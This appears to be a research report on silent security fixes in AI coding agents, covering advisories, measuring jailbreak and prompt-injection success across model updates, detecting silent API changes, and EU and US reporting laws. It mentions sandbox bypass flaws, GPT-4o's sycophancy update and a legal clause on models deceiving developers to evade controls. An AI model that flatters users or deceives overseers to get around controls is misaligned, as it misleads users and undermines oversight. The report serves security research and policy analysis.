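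Changelogs are a possible substitute for advisories, but reading them takes a lot of work. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted 385 versions and 5,132 entries in Claude Code's changelog between April 2025 and early September 2026, or about ten entries a day. CyberScoop reports that Backslash read the entries for April to early June 2026 and found more than 30 security-relevant fixes that Anthropic hadn't otherwise publicised. They included fixes for leaked login credentials and a bypass of the protection against destructive deletions.

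Anthropic listed these fixes, so "partly disclosed" describes them better than "silent". Backslash said that Anthropic tends to "patch fast and document more than anyone". But Backslash found more than 30 fixes in about two months, while AKAOMA's list had only 27 records for Anthropic over about nine months. This suggests that formal records greatly understate the number of security fixes, though Backslash may have counted minor changes that wouldn't qualify for a record.

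Publishing an advisory for each of those fixes would also have a drawback, since a flood of minor advisories could distract late updaters from the few that matter. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in that period and down from 1.9% a year earlier. Most late updaters will therefore never face an attack through any given flaw.

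The low ratio doesn't justify silence about serious flaws, because customers need information to identify the dangerous 1.4%, and the calculation leaves out flaws without CVE IDs. The ratio also isn't a forecast for any particular product. VulnCheck (2026) reports that attackers have begun to exploit AI products, including agents. A flaw in an agent that holds credentials and reads strangers' text may be more attractive to attackers than the average flaw, but there isn't enough data to estimate how likely it is to be exploited.

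There is little good evidence on whether disclosure speeds patching. Abbasi found that organisations had repaired 12.1% of affected installations before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue in 2025, and 65% by 28 days after the listing. The listing probably contributed to the increase, but routine updates would have fixed some cases anyway, and every flaw in the data was already public. A proper test would compare disclosed and silent fixes for flaws of similar severity in the same product. Agent vendors probably have the version data to do this, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

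### A worked example

The value of an advisory depends on how many installations it affects and for how long. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a vendor fixes a flaw in an agent with 100,000 installations. Of these, 80,000 update automatically, in two days on average. The other 20,000 are pinned and take an average of 20 days to update if the vendor publishes an advisory, or 90 days if it doesn't. Each day that an installation remains open to the flaw counts as one exposed installation-day.

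- With an advisory: 80,000 × 2 + 20,000 × 20 = 560,000 exposed installation-days
- Without an advisory: 80,000 × 2 + 20,000 × 90 = 1,960,000 exposed installation-days

The expected number of successful attacks after the fix is the number of exposed installation-days multiplied by the attack rate, which is the number of successful attacks per exposed installation-day. The advisory cuts exposure from 1,960,000 installation-days to 560,000, a factor of 3.5, so it reduces harm if it multiplies the attack rate by less than 3.5. This assumes that every successful attack does the same damage.

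The result depends heavily on how quickly pinned customers update after the advisory. If they take as long as 43 days, Verizon's median for ordinary software, the threshold falls to 1.9.

| Average lag of pinned installations with an advisory | Exposed installation-days | Increase in the attack rate that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 560,000 | 3.5 times |
| 43 days | 1,020,000 | 1.9 times |
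| 60 days | 1,360,000 | 1.4 times |
| 90 days (no response) | 1,960,000 | None, since there is no benefit |

It is unclear whether an advisory would increase attacks by a factor of 3.5. In the study of Linux kernel flaws by Pu and colleagues, the stronger AI agent succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the fix came with steps for reproducing the flaw as when the fix's message didn't acknowledge a problem. For the weaker agent, the ratio was about 3.3. Both ratios are below 3.5, and an advisory doesn't have to include such steps. But these ratios compare only success rates, and an advisory could also increase the number of people who try.

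The multiplier is also hard to interpret for most flaws, because their attack rate would be close to zero without an advisory. If nobody would have noticed a silent fix, even a handful of attacks caused by an advisory would exceed the threshold. This is a reason for caution about publishing advisories for obscure flaws in installed software, but a much weaker one if the repaired code is public, since attackers can then find the fix without an advisory.

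The calculation so far leaves out the time before the fix. According to Guan, the second Claude Code sandbox flaw existed for 163 days before Anthropic released a corrected version. With the hypothetical 100,000 installations, that would be 16.3 million exposed installation-days. Adding the days after the fix brings the total to about 16.9 million with an advisory and 18.3 million without, so the advisory would reduce total exposure by only about 8%.

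This comparison somewhat overstates exposure before the fix because it treats all 100,000 installations as present from the first day and using the vulnerable setting. In the real case, the setting applied only to users who had approved a family of addresses with a wildcard. Attacks were also probably less likely on any given day before the fix, because fewer people knew about the flaw. Even so, the usual argument about silent patching concerns the days after a fix, and most of the exposure may already have happened by then.

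### Looking back after a fix

No update can shorten the period before a fix, but a notice can limit the damage from that period by prompting customers to check their logs and replace credentials. An attacker who copied an access key in January could still use it after an update in April, unless the key had expired or been replaced.

Security companies made this argument about cloud services well before coding agents became common. In TechTarget's 2023 article *Vendors criticize Microsoft for repeated security failings*, Amit Yoran, then Tenable's chief executive, criticised Microsoft for quietly fixing flaws on its own servers. He said customers who don't know about a flaw "can't go back and inspect the activity and your configurations". His point also applies to installed agents, including those that update automatically. In the worked example, the advisory doesn't shorten the update lag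 for the 80,000 automatic installations, but their owners have as much reason as anyone else to check past activity and configurations.

Customers can look back only as far as their logs go. After a Chinese spying campaign in 2023, Microsoft said it would extend the default retention of its standard customer logs from 90 days to 180. Suppose a company kept the relevant records of its Claude Code use for one of those periods. With 180 days of logs, it could have reviewed all 163 days of exposure if it had been notified on the day of the fix. By May 20, when Guan published his findings, 180 days of logs would have gone back only to November 21, missing the first month. With 90 days of logs, the company could have checked only the last six weeks of exposure by then.

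If the logs are already gone, customers can still replace their credentials, though they may never learn whether anyone stole them.

Reviewing past activity takes time, and most customers who do it will probably find nothing. A precise advisory reduces this work by listing the vulnerable versions and settings. For the second sandbox flaw, users without a wildcard setting could have learned from such an advisory that they had nothing to check.

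## What undisclosed changes do to safety measurements over time

Customers need to know when a flaw existed so they can check their logs. Researchers who track whether an agent is getting safer need a fuller record, because almost any change to the agent can affect their results. Suppose a research group runs the same attacks on an agent in January and June, and fewer succeed in June. The vendor may have made the agent safer, but something else may also have changed.

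### What a comparison needs

The group has to run the same test both times, with the same attacks, number of attempts and rule for what counts as a success. It has to know which model and harness each run used. It also needs a dated record of what the vendor changed between runs, because the results alone can't show which part of the agent caused the difference.

Suppose a vendor silently adds an input filter in April, between two rounds of a group's attack tests. Fewer attacks would succeed in the June round, but a business that calls the model without the filter would be no safer. Retraining the model could produce the same drop and protect that business too. If the vendor also loosened a permission setting between the rounds, either fix might not show up in the results.

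Measured attack success depends heavily on what counts as a success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of four generations of Google's open Gemma models, found that counting every answer that wasn't a refusal, rather than only harmful answers, overstated attack success by a factor of 2 to 3. For attacks carried over from one generation to another, the factor was 6 to 16.

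Researchers also need to know how much their results vary when the model hasn't changed. Models answer differently each time, and the AI judges that often score the answers make mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a difference measured over time has to be clearly larger than that noise to be evidence that the model changed.

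### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind also shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

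The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the programming test measured formatting. The June version put extra characters around its code, so the code couldn't run as delivered. With the extra text removed, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70% between the two versions. The original drop still mattered to anyone whose software ran the output directly, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

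The critique also found that the original test used only prime numbers. On composite numbers without small factors, the March version usually guessed "prime" and the June version usually guessed "composite", so neither was checking whether the number was prime. The revised paper added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop. But those numbers were drawn at random, so more than half were probably even and easy to recognise. The disagreement is therefore partly about which numbers make a fair test.

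The safety results are less open to the formatting objection because the researchers labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training), it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate with the jailbreak barely changed, from 100% to 96%.

The fall for GPT-4 is far too large to be noise, but its cause is uncertain. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. But they tested only one jailbreak, the most popular one on a public website, so OpenAI may have trained the model to resist that jailbreak specifically.

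Both versions carried dates, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI silently changed a snapshot. The study was possible only because OpenAI kept the March version available. According to the critique, the company maintained snapshots for only a few months at the time.

### What a model snapshot leaves open

A dated snapshot is still much better than an API name that points to whichever version is current. Kaplan describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using an API name that OpenAI can point to a newer version. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. With a dated snapshot, they could have tested whether a new version caused the reversal.

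But a snapshot covers only the model, and the servers that run it can also affect the answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug could have affected most of one researcher's test and none of another's.

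The effect also depended on which company ran the model. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so two groups testing the same model through different companies could have got different results. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic gave no figures for any effect on safety.

Even the date in a system prompt can change a test result. Many open models come with a template that inserts the current date there. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only that date while testing six open models on four benchmarks. A median of 6.6% of test items switched between correct and incorrect between two plausible dates, and moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. Overall accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because most of the switches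 cancelled out.

On Llama-3.2-3B, changing the date also made 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail. None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. The models tested were fairly small, so the effect may be weaker in the models behind commercial agents. But outside researchers can't check this by holding the date constant if the vendor inserts it on its own servers.

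A vendor could also change a safety result without changing the model, by shortening or disabling reasoning by default. Kaplan trained a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The evidence for this comes from one small model.

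A snapshot also doesn't keep the harness from changing. Researchers can keep an old copy of an installed agent, but the vendor may stop it from working, as Anthropic did when it forced old versions of Claude Code to update. Forced updates protect customers, but they also prevent researchers from repeating earlier tests. Researchers can't keep a copy of a hosted agent, so when OpenAI moved all Atlas users to a retrained model, outsiders lost the version they would have needed for comparison.

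### Detecting silent changes from outside

Researchers can check whether a model behind an API has changed even if the vendor doesn't announce it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as the API and a trusted copy of the model, or the same API on two dates. If the two sources' answers differ more than chance would explain, the tester concludes that the models aren't the same.

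*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide commercial models. It found that the answers from one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed statistically from those of the official models. A researcher who used that service would have measured the wrong system. Passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts used. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also considered providers that evade benchmarks or substitute another model for only some requests.

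Cost used to make continuous checks impractical. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper method. They send a single letter, request one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and record the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compare averages over several requests.

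Most APIs don't reveal these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of responding endpoints (model-and-provider combinations) revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the answer, so the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes one of the words stop appearing.

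The researchers tested these methods on open models that they had altered slightly, for example by a few steps of extra training. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Study | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
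| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Nearly tied prompts | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing, without random sampling | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |

The two studies used different sets of altered models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable across years. An AUC of 0.9 is also less useful for hourly monitoring than it sounds, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms over 8,760 checks a year. The 2025 study avoided this problem by flagging only very large shifts.

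That study monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply. The others, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

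The study found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which is mildly reassuring about the company's snapshots. But with 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year.

The 2026 study monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog showed that one occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different model. This confirms that the method can find real changes, but the other seven lack direct confirmation.

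Some changes are harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tested three detection methods on models compressed to save computing power. None reliably detected mild compression in two of the three models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found stronger compression easier to detect with a suitable prompt. In that test, about 72 queries would be enough to detect a provider sending one request in ten to the compressed model.

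More seriously for research on silent fixes, these tools can show that something changed, but not whether it was a security repair or new hardware. They also probably miss a filter that blocks only suspicious inputs, since a harmless one-letter prompt would pass through it as before. Because they test the model's API, they don't cover the harness on a customer's computer.

### Changes in ChatGPT and Claude Code

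Vendors have sometimes explained a change after users complained about it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous model on April 28, which took about a day. Within a week, a researcher could have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again, all under the same name.

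OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't proactively announced the update and that its release notes had said too little. Its evaluations had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI couldn't immediately isolate the cause even with full access, so outsiders had little chance of doing so.

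The Claude Code quality problems of spring 2026 show how quickly a harness can change around the same model. The dates Anthropic published allow us to reconstruct the default setup a Claude Opus 4.6 user would have had in each period, assuming they installed updates promptly.

| Period in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Other change affecting quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | None |
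| March 4–25 | Medium | None |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning |
| April 7–9 | High | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning |
| April 10–15 | High | None |
| April 16–19 | High | System-prompt line asking for shorter replies |
| From April 20 | High | None |

The configuration changed six times in under seven weeks. A comparison between March 1 and April 12 would have been fair as far as these three changes go, but the bug was present on April 8, so testing on that date could have skewed the results. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a short automated test would have missed it, while a person who returned to a session after lunch might have noticed it.

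Anthropic said the API was unaffected, so an outside monitor that tested only the API would presumably have found nothing. But users noticed, and Fortune's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported their complaints on April 14, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

Not all of these changes were silent, since Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting in the product when introducing it. The company didn't report whether any of them affected security. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Publishing the results with dates would give outside researchers much of the record they need.

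### General improvements and fixes for known attacks

Even with a complete record of changes, a researcher can mistake a narrow fix for a general improvement. A vendor can train a model on published attacks or add a filter that recognises them. Either change helps customers if attackers use the published methods, but the agent may be just as vulnerable to new ones.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. The permanent set can reveal fixes that have stopped working, as happened with part of the Copilot Studio logging fix. The fresh set tests whether an improvement extends beyond the known cases.

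*RADE* also suggests measuring how often two versions respond to the same request with a different type of outcome, such as answering instead of refusing. This can reveal changes that an average hides. For example, if an update is tested on 500 attacks and blocks 50 that used to work but lets through 50 that used to fail, the success rate stays the same even though the outcome changed for 20% of the attacks.

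In the Gemma study, new attacks developed against each generation succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 and 33.7% on Gemma 3. But only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. Anyone who reran the successful Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen nearly all of them fail, and might have wrongly concluded that the newer model was much safer.

This could have happened even if Google hadn't targeted those attacks. The search process had tailored them to one model's weaknesses, so many would have failed on any other model. The study ran each search only three times, which is too few to establish that Gemma 3 was really worse.

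New models don't always look safer on old tests, though. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested two generations of commercial models with the same 726 prompts. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and slightly less often on the newer models from two other families.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher tries a public set of 500 attacks on an agent, and 60 succeed (12%). After an unexplained update, 20 of the same 500 attacks succeed (4%). The researcher then develops 500 new attacks in a similar way, and 55 of those succeed (11%).

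The standard error measures how far a result would typically vary by chance. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives:

- Public set before the update: √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) = 1.45 percentage points
- Public set after the update: √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.88 points
- Fresh set after the update: √(0.11 × 0.89 / 500) = 1.40 points

The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

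| Comparison with the original 12% | Fall | Standard error of the difference | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set after the update (4%) | 8 points | 1.70 points | 4.7 |
| Fresh set after the update (11%) | 1 point | 2.02 points | 0.5 |

Only the fall on the public set is clearly larger than noise, so the update clearly helped against the public attacks, but there is no good evidence that it helped more generally. The result for the fresh set is compatible with anything from a 5-point improvement to a 3-point deterioration. Reliably detecting a true fall from 12% to 11% would take about 16,000 attempts before the update and another 16,000 after it.

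The researcher also can't conclude that the vendor targeted the public set, because the fresh attacks may be stronger. If 20% of them would have succeeded before the update, the fall to 11% would be a substantial general improvement. The researcher would have to run the fresh attacks on the old version to find out, which is impossible if the vendor has replaced it on its own servers.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but public attack sets often contain many variations of the same idea. Kaplan cites research by Messing, who found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the public set's standard error were 60% too small, its true value would be 4.2 points, and even the 8-point fall would be slightly less than two standard errors. However, comparing each public attack's outcome before and after the update would usually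 be more precise than comparing the two averages.

### Safety documentation and outside reports

Vendors' safety documents would be the natural place to record changes, but many agents have little documentation of any kind. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

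Only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index website reports that, of the 13 agents with the greatest autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because it may describe different tools, permissions and filters. Missing entries don't prove that a company did no testing, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and only four companies sent substantive comments.

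The Index recorded each agent only once, so it can't show whether vendors update system cards after release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". That leaves out smaller updates, and OpenAI expected the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to be one of those. Unless a card lists later revisions, it's safest to treat it as a description of the product at launch.

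Outside reports can fill part of the gap by independently recording when somebody found a flaw, but they often don't reach every affected vendor. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that they used incompatible categories and asked for different information. A researcher whose attack works on a dozen products may have to fill in a separate form for each.

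Shayne Longpre and other researchers earlier argued that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. Their new system, FLARE-AI, accepts both and can prepare one report for several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Users must answer only six questions but can answer up to 30. As of July 2026, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

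This would have suited Guan's attack through GitHub, which affected three vendors. A public copy of the report could also have helped researchers date the weakness, but it wouldn't have shown when each vendor changed its product or whether the change worked.

Some vendors may not want such reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of the vendors it studied had policies that didn't mention AI, and another 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. If a company doesn't accept reports about a model's behaviour, outsiders have even less reason to expect the company to tell them when it changes that behaviour.

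### Why vendors don't document every change

Vendors have reasonable objections to publishing a full record. They change their products constantly, and most changes have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and each could combine many minor adjustments. Claude Code's changelog already grows by about ten entries a day. Few customers would read a longer one, but researchers could search a simple dated log of which parts of the agent changed.

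People might also use the record to get around filters, but as with other incomplete fixes, the vendor can keep the details private. To interpret their results, researchers mostly need to know when the vendor changed a filter and which products use it. Even disclosing that much might encourage some attackers to test the filter, though the risk seems small for a popular agent that people already attack regularly.

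Keeping old versions available to everyone is harder to justify, because they take up computing capacity and customers who stay on them remain exposed to their weaknesses. A vendor could instead restrict an old version to approved researchers, or to evaluators with inside access, who could then run new attacks on both versions while customers use the stronger one.

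## What regulators and incident databases are told

A vendor that doesn't tell its customers about a fix may still have to tell a government. Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union have had to report some security flaws to the authorities, and several newer laws require reports about dangerous AI systems. Nearly all of these duties apply only after an attack or serious harm, so a vendor that fixes a flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it usually doesn't have to report it. The main exception is an EU duty, starting in December 2027, to publish information about fixed flaws.

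### Reports to European authorities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which include installed programs such as Claude Code. A manufacturer must report a flaw when it learns that a malicious actor has exploited it. The legal test, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is reliable evidence that someone exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. Finding a flaw through good-faith testing doesn't meet this test.

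The manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available, so a quick fix doesn't remove the duty to report if an attack has already happened. The reports go through a single online platform to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). That team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and gives market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the law. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on September 14 that the platform was live.

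The public doesn't see these reports, but the manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may inform them. Once a remedy is available, ENISA can add the flaw to a public European database, but only if the flaw is already publicly known and the manufacturer agrees.

Manufacturers' duty to report exploitation depends on when they learned of it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that they don't have to report exploitation they knew about before September 11, but must report any they learn about later, even if they knew about the flaw itself earlier. A customer complaint or media report can start the reporting period, according to the firm's *CRA reporting obligations*. So if a customer found proof tomorrow that somebody had exploited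 the second Claude Code sandbox flaw in January 2026, Anthropic would probably have to report it, months after the fix.

Customers who were never told about a flaw have little reason to search their logs for signs of it, so the vendor may never receive the evidence that would trigger a report. A silent fix can therefore keep a flaw out of the reporting system without the vendor breaking any rule.

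Manufacturers also have to report "severe incidents", but an ordinary programming mistake in a sandbox probably doesn't qualify. The definition could seem to cover a broken sandbox, because it includes incidents that could weaken a product's protection of sensitive data, even if they haven't. However, the Act's introductory text describes incidents that disrupt the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers updates.

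Anyone may report a flaw voluntarily, whether or not attackers have used it, although ENISA planned to enable this only after the September launch. A researcher like Guan could use voluntary reporting to make sure a European authority knew about a flaw. The authority would have to protect the information he provided, so customers might be no better informed.

ENISA's vulnerability form has a field for when a remedy became available, but no separate field for when the flaw first appeared in the product. Even with a complete report, an authority would know when the exposure window could have closed but might not know when it opened, which customers need to know.

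### The duty to publish fixed flaws

From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to publicly disclose fixed flaws once a security update is available. The disclosure must describe the flaw, its impact and its severity, identify the affected product, and clearly explain how users can fix it. This would make most silent fixes to installed software unlawful. Pointing to a public commit, as Anthropic did for the second sandbox flaw, almost certainly wouldn't be enough. A record that named only the library might not be enough either, because users must be able to identify the product.

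Manufacturers may delay publication in "duly justified cases" until users have had the chance to install the update, but the law doesn't specify a number of days. Most users of software that updates itself have that chance almost at once, so a delay like Amazon's three months for Kiro would be hard to defend on this ground. A vendor could make a better case if other companies had included its agent in their products and needed time to ship the fix.

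Where technically feasible, manufacturers will have to provide security updates separately from new features, so customers who delay updating for fear that a new version will behave differently could install the fix alone. Manufacturers will also have to keep an inventory of each product's main components, which would let an authority establish that Claude Code contains the sandbox library. They don't have to publish the inventory, so customers might not be able to check for themselves.

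Existing products may be exempt from the publication duty for a while. If a product was put on the market before December 11, 2027, the main rules apply only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's account of the Commission's guidance, adds that even then the manufacturer doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance. An update can count as substantial if it materially changes data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach. A coding agent that keeps gaining tools would probably undergo a substantial modification eventually. Its vendor could still dispute when that happened and which parts the duty then covers, and the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

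### Hosted agents

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products and generally excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example that an app installed on a phone is covered, but a web application reached only through a browser usually isn't. By that test, the Act probably doesn't cover ChatGPT in a browser window, but it does cover OpenAI's Atlas, a browser that users install. Browsers are also on the Act's list of important products, which face stricter checks.

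European Union rules cover the server side of an installed agent if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the agent couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Claude Code can do very little without a model, so the rules probably cover the servers that Anthropic runs for it. Coverage is less clear for customers who reach the model through Amazon, because the rules exclude cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

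It is also unclear whether a silent server-side fix would break the publication duty. The duty begins when "a security update has been made available", which sounds like a download rather than a change on the vendor's own servers. But the Act's stated purpose is to secure products in their entirety, wherever the processing happens, so an authority could reasonably apply the duty to both the software on the user's device and the part that runs on the vendor's servers. Retraining is even harder to classify, because the vendor could deny that it has "fixed" anything if attacks on the new model sometimes work.

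Cloud services fall under a separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, which has its own incident reports. But those reports are also required only after an incident, so the directive doesn't fill this gap.

### Laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to a death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), lists detecting risks early among its aims, which fits poorly with a duty that begins after the harm has occurred.

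Article 73's reporting duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the law in July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement to December 2, 2027, and for AI inside already regulated products to August 2, 2028. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates. A general-purpose coding agent wouldn't normally be high-risk anyway.

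Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and that the office will receive serious-incident reports. Claude Code is such a system. Microsoft 365 Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, so national authorities may be responsible for it. If so, similar flaws in the two agents could be handled by different regulators.

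A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the law calls models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, adds deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights would count as a breach. A harness flaw that nobody is known to have exploited probably wouldn't have to be reported, partly because the duty concerns the model and partly because no breach is known to have occurred.

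California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a still narrower trigger for reporting. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no harm results, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

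SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, which could include a retrained one. The largest developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in these reports, but the reports wouldn't necessarily mention that the retraining closed a route for prompt injection.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An ordinary security flaw in an agent would rarely come near the threshold for reporting.

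The US federal government has no comparable reporting law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The framework concerns new models, so it doesn't seem to cover fixes to agents already on sale.

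The government has other ways to get information from vendors. *Policy Pulse* describes how the government lifted export controls on two Anthropic models on June 30, 2026, and warned in a letter that the controls could return if the company broke its commitments. A vendor in that position might tell officials about a serious flaw even if no law required it to, and outsiders wouldn't know whether it had.

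| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Public? | Covers a flaw fixed before any known harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting (since September 2026) | Known malicious exploitation, or a severe incident | National CSIRT and ENISA | No, but the vendor must inform affected users | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, publication (from December 2027) | A security update for a flaw | The public | Yes | Yes for installed software, uncertain for servers |
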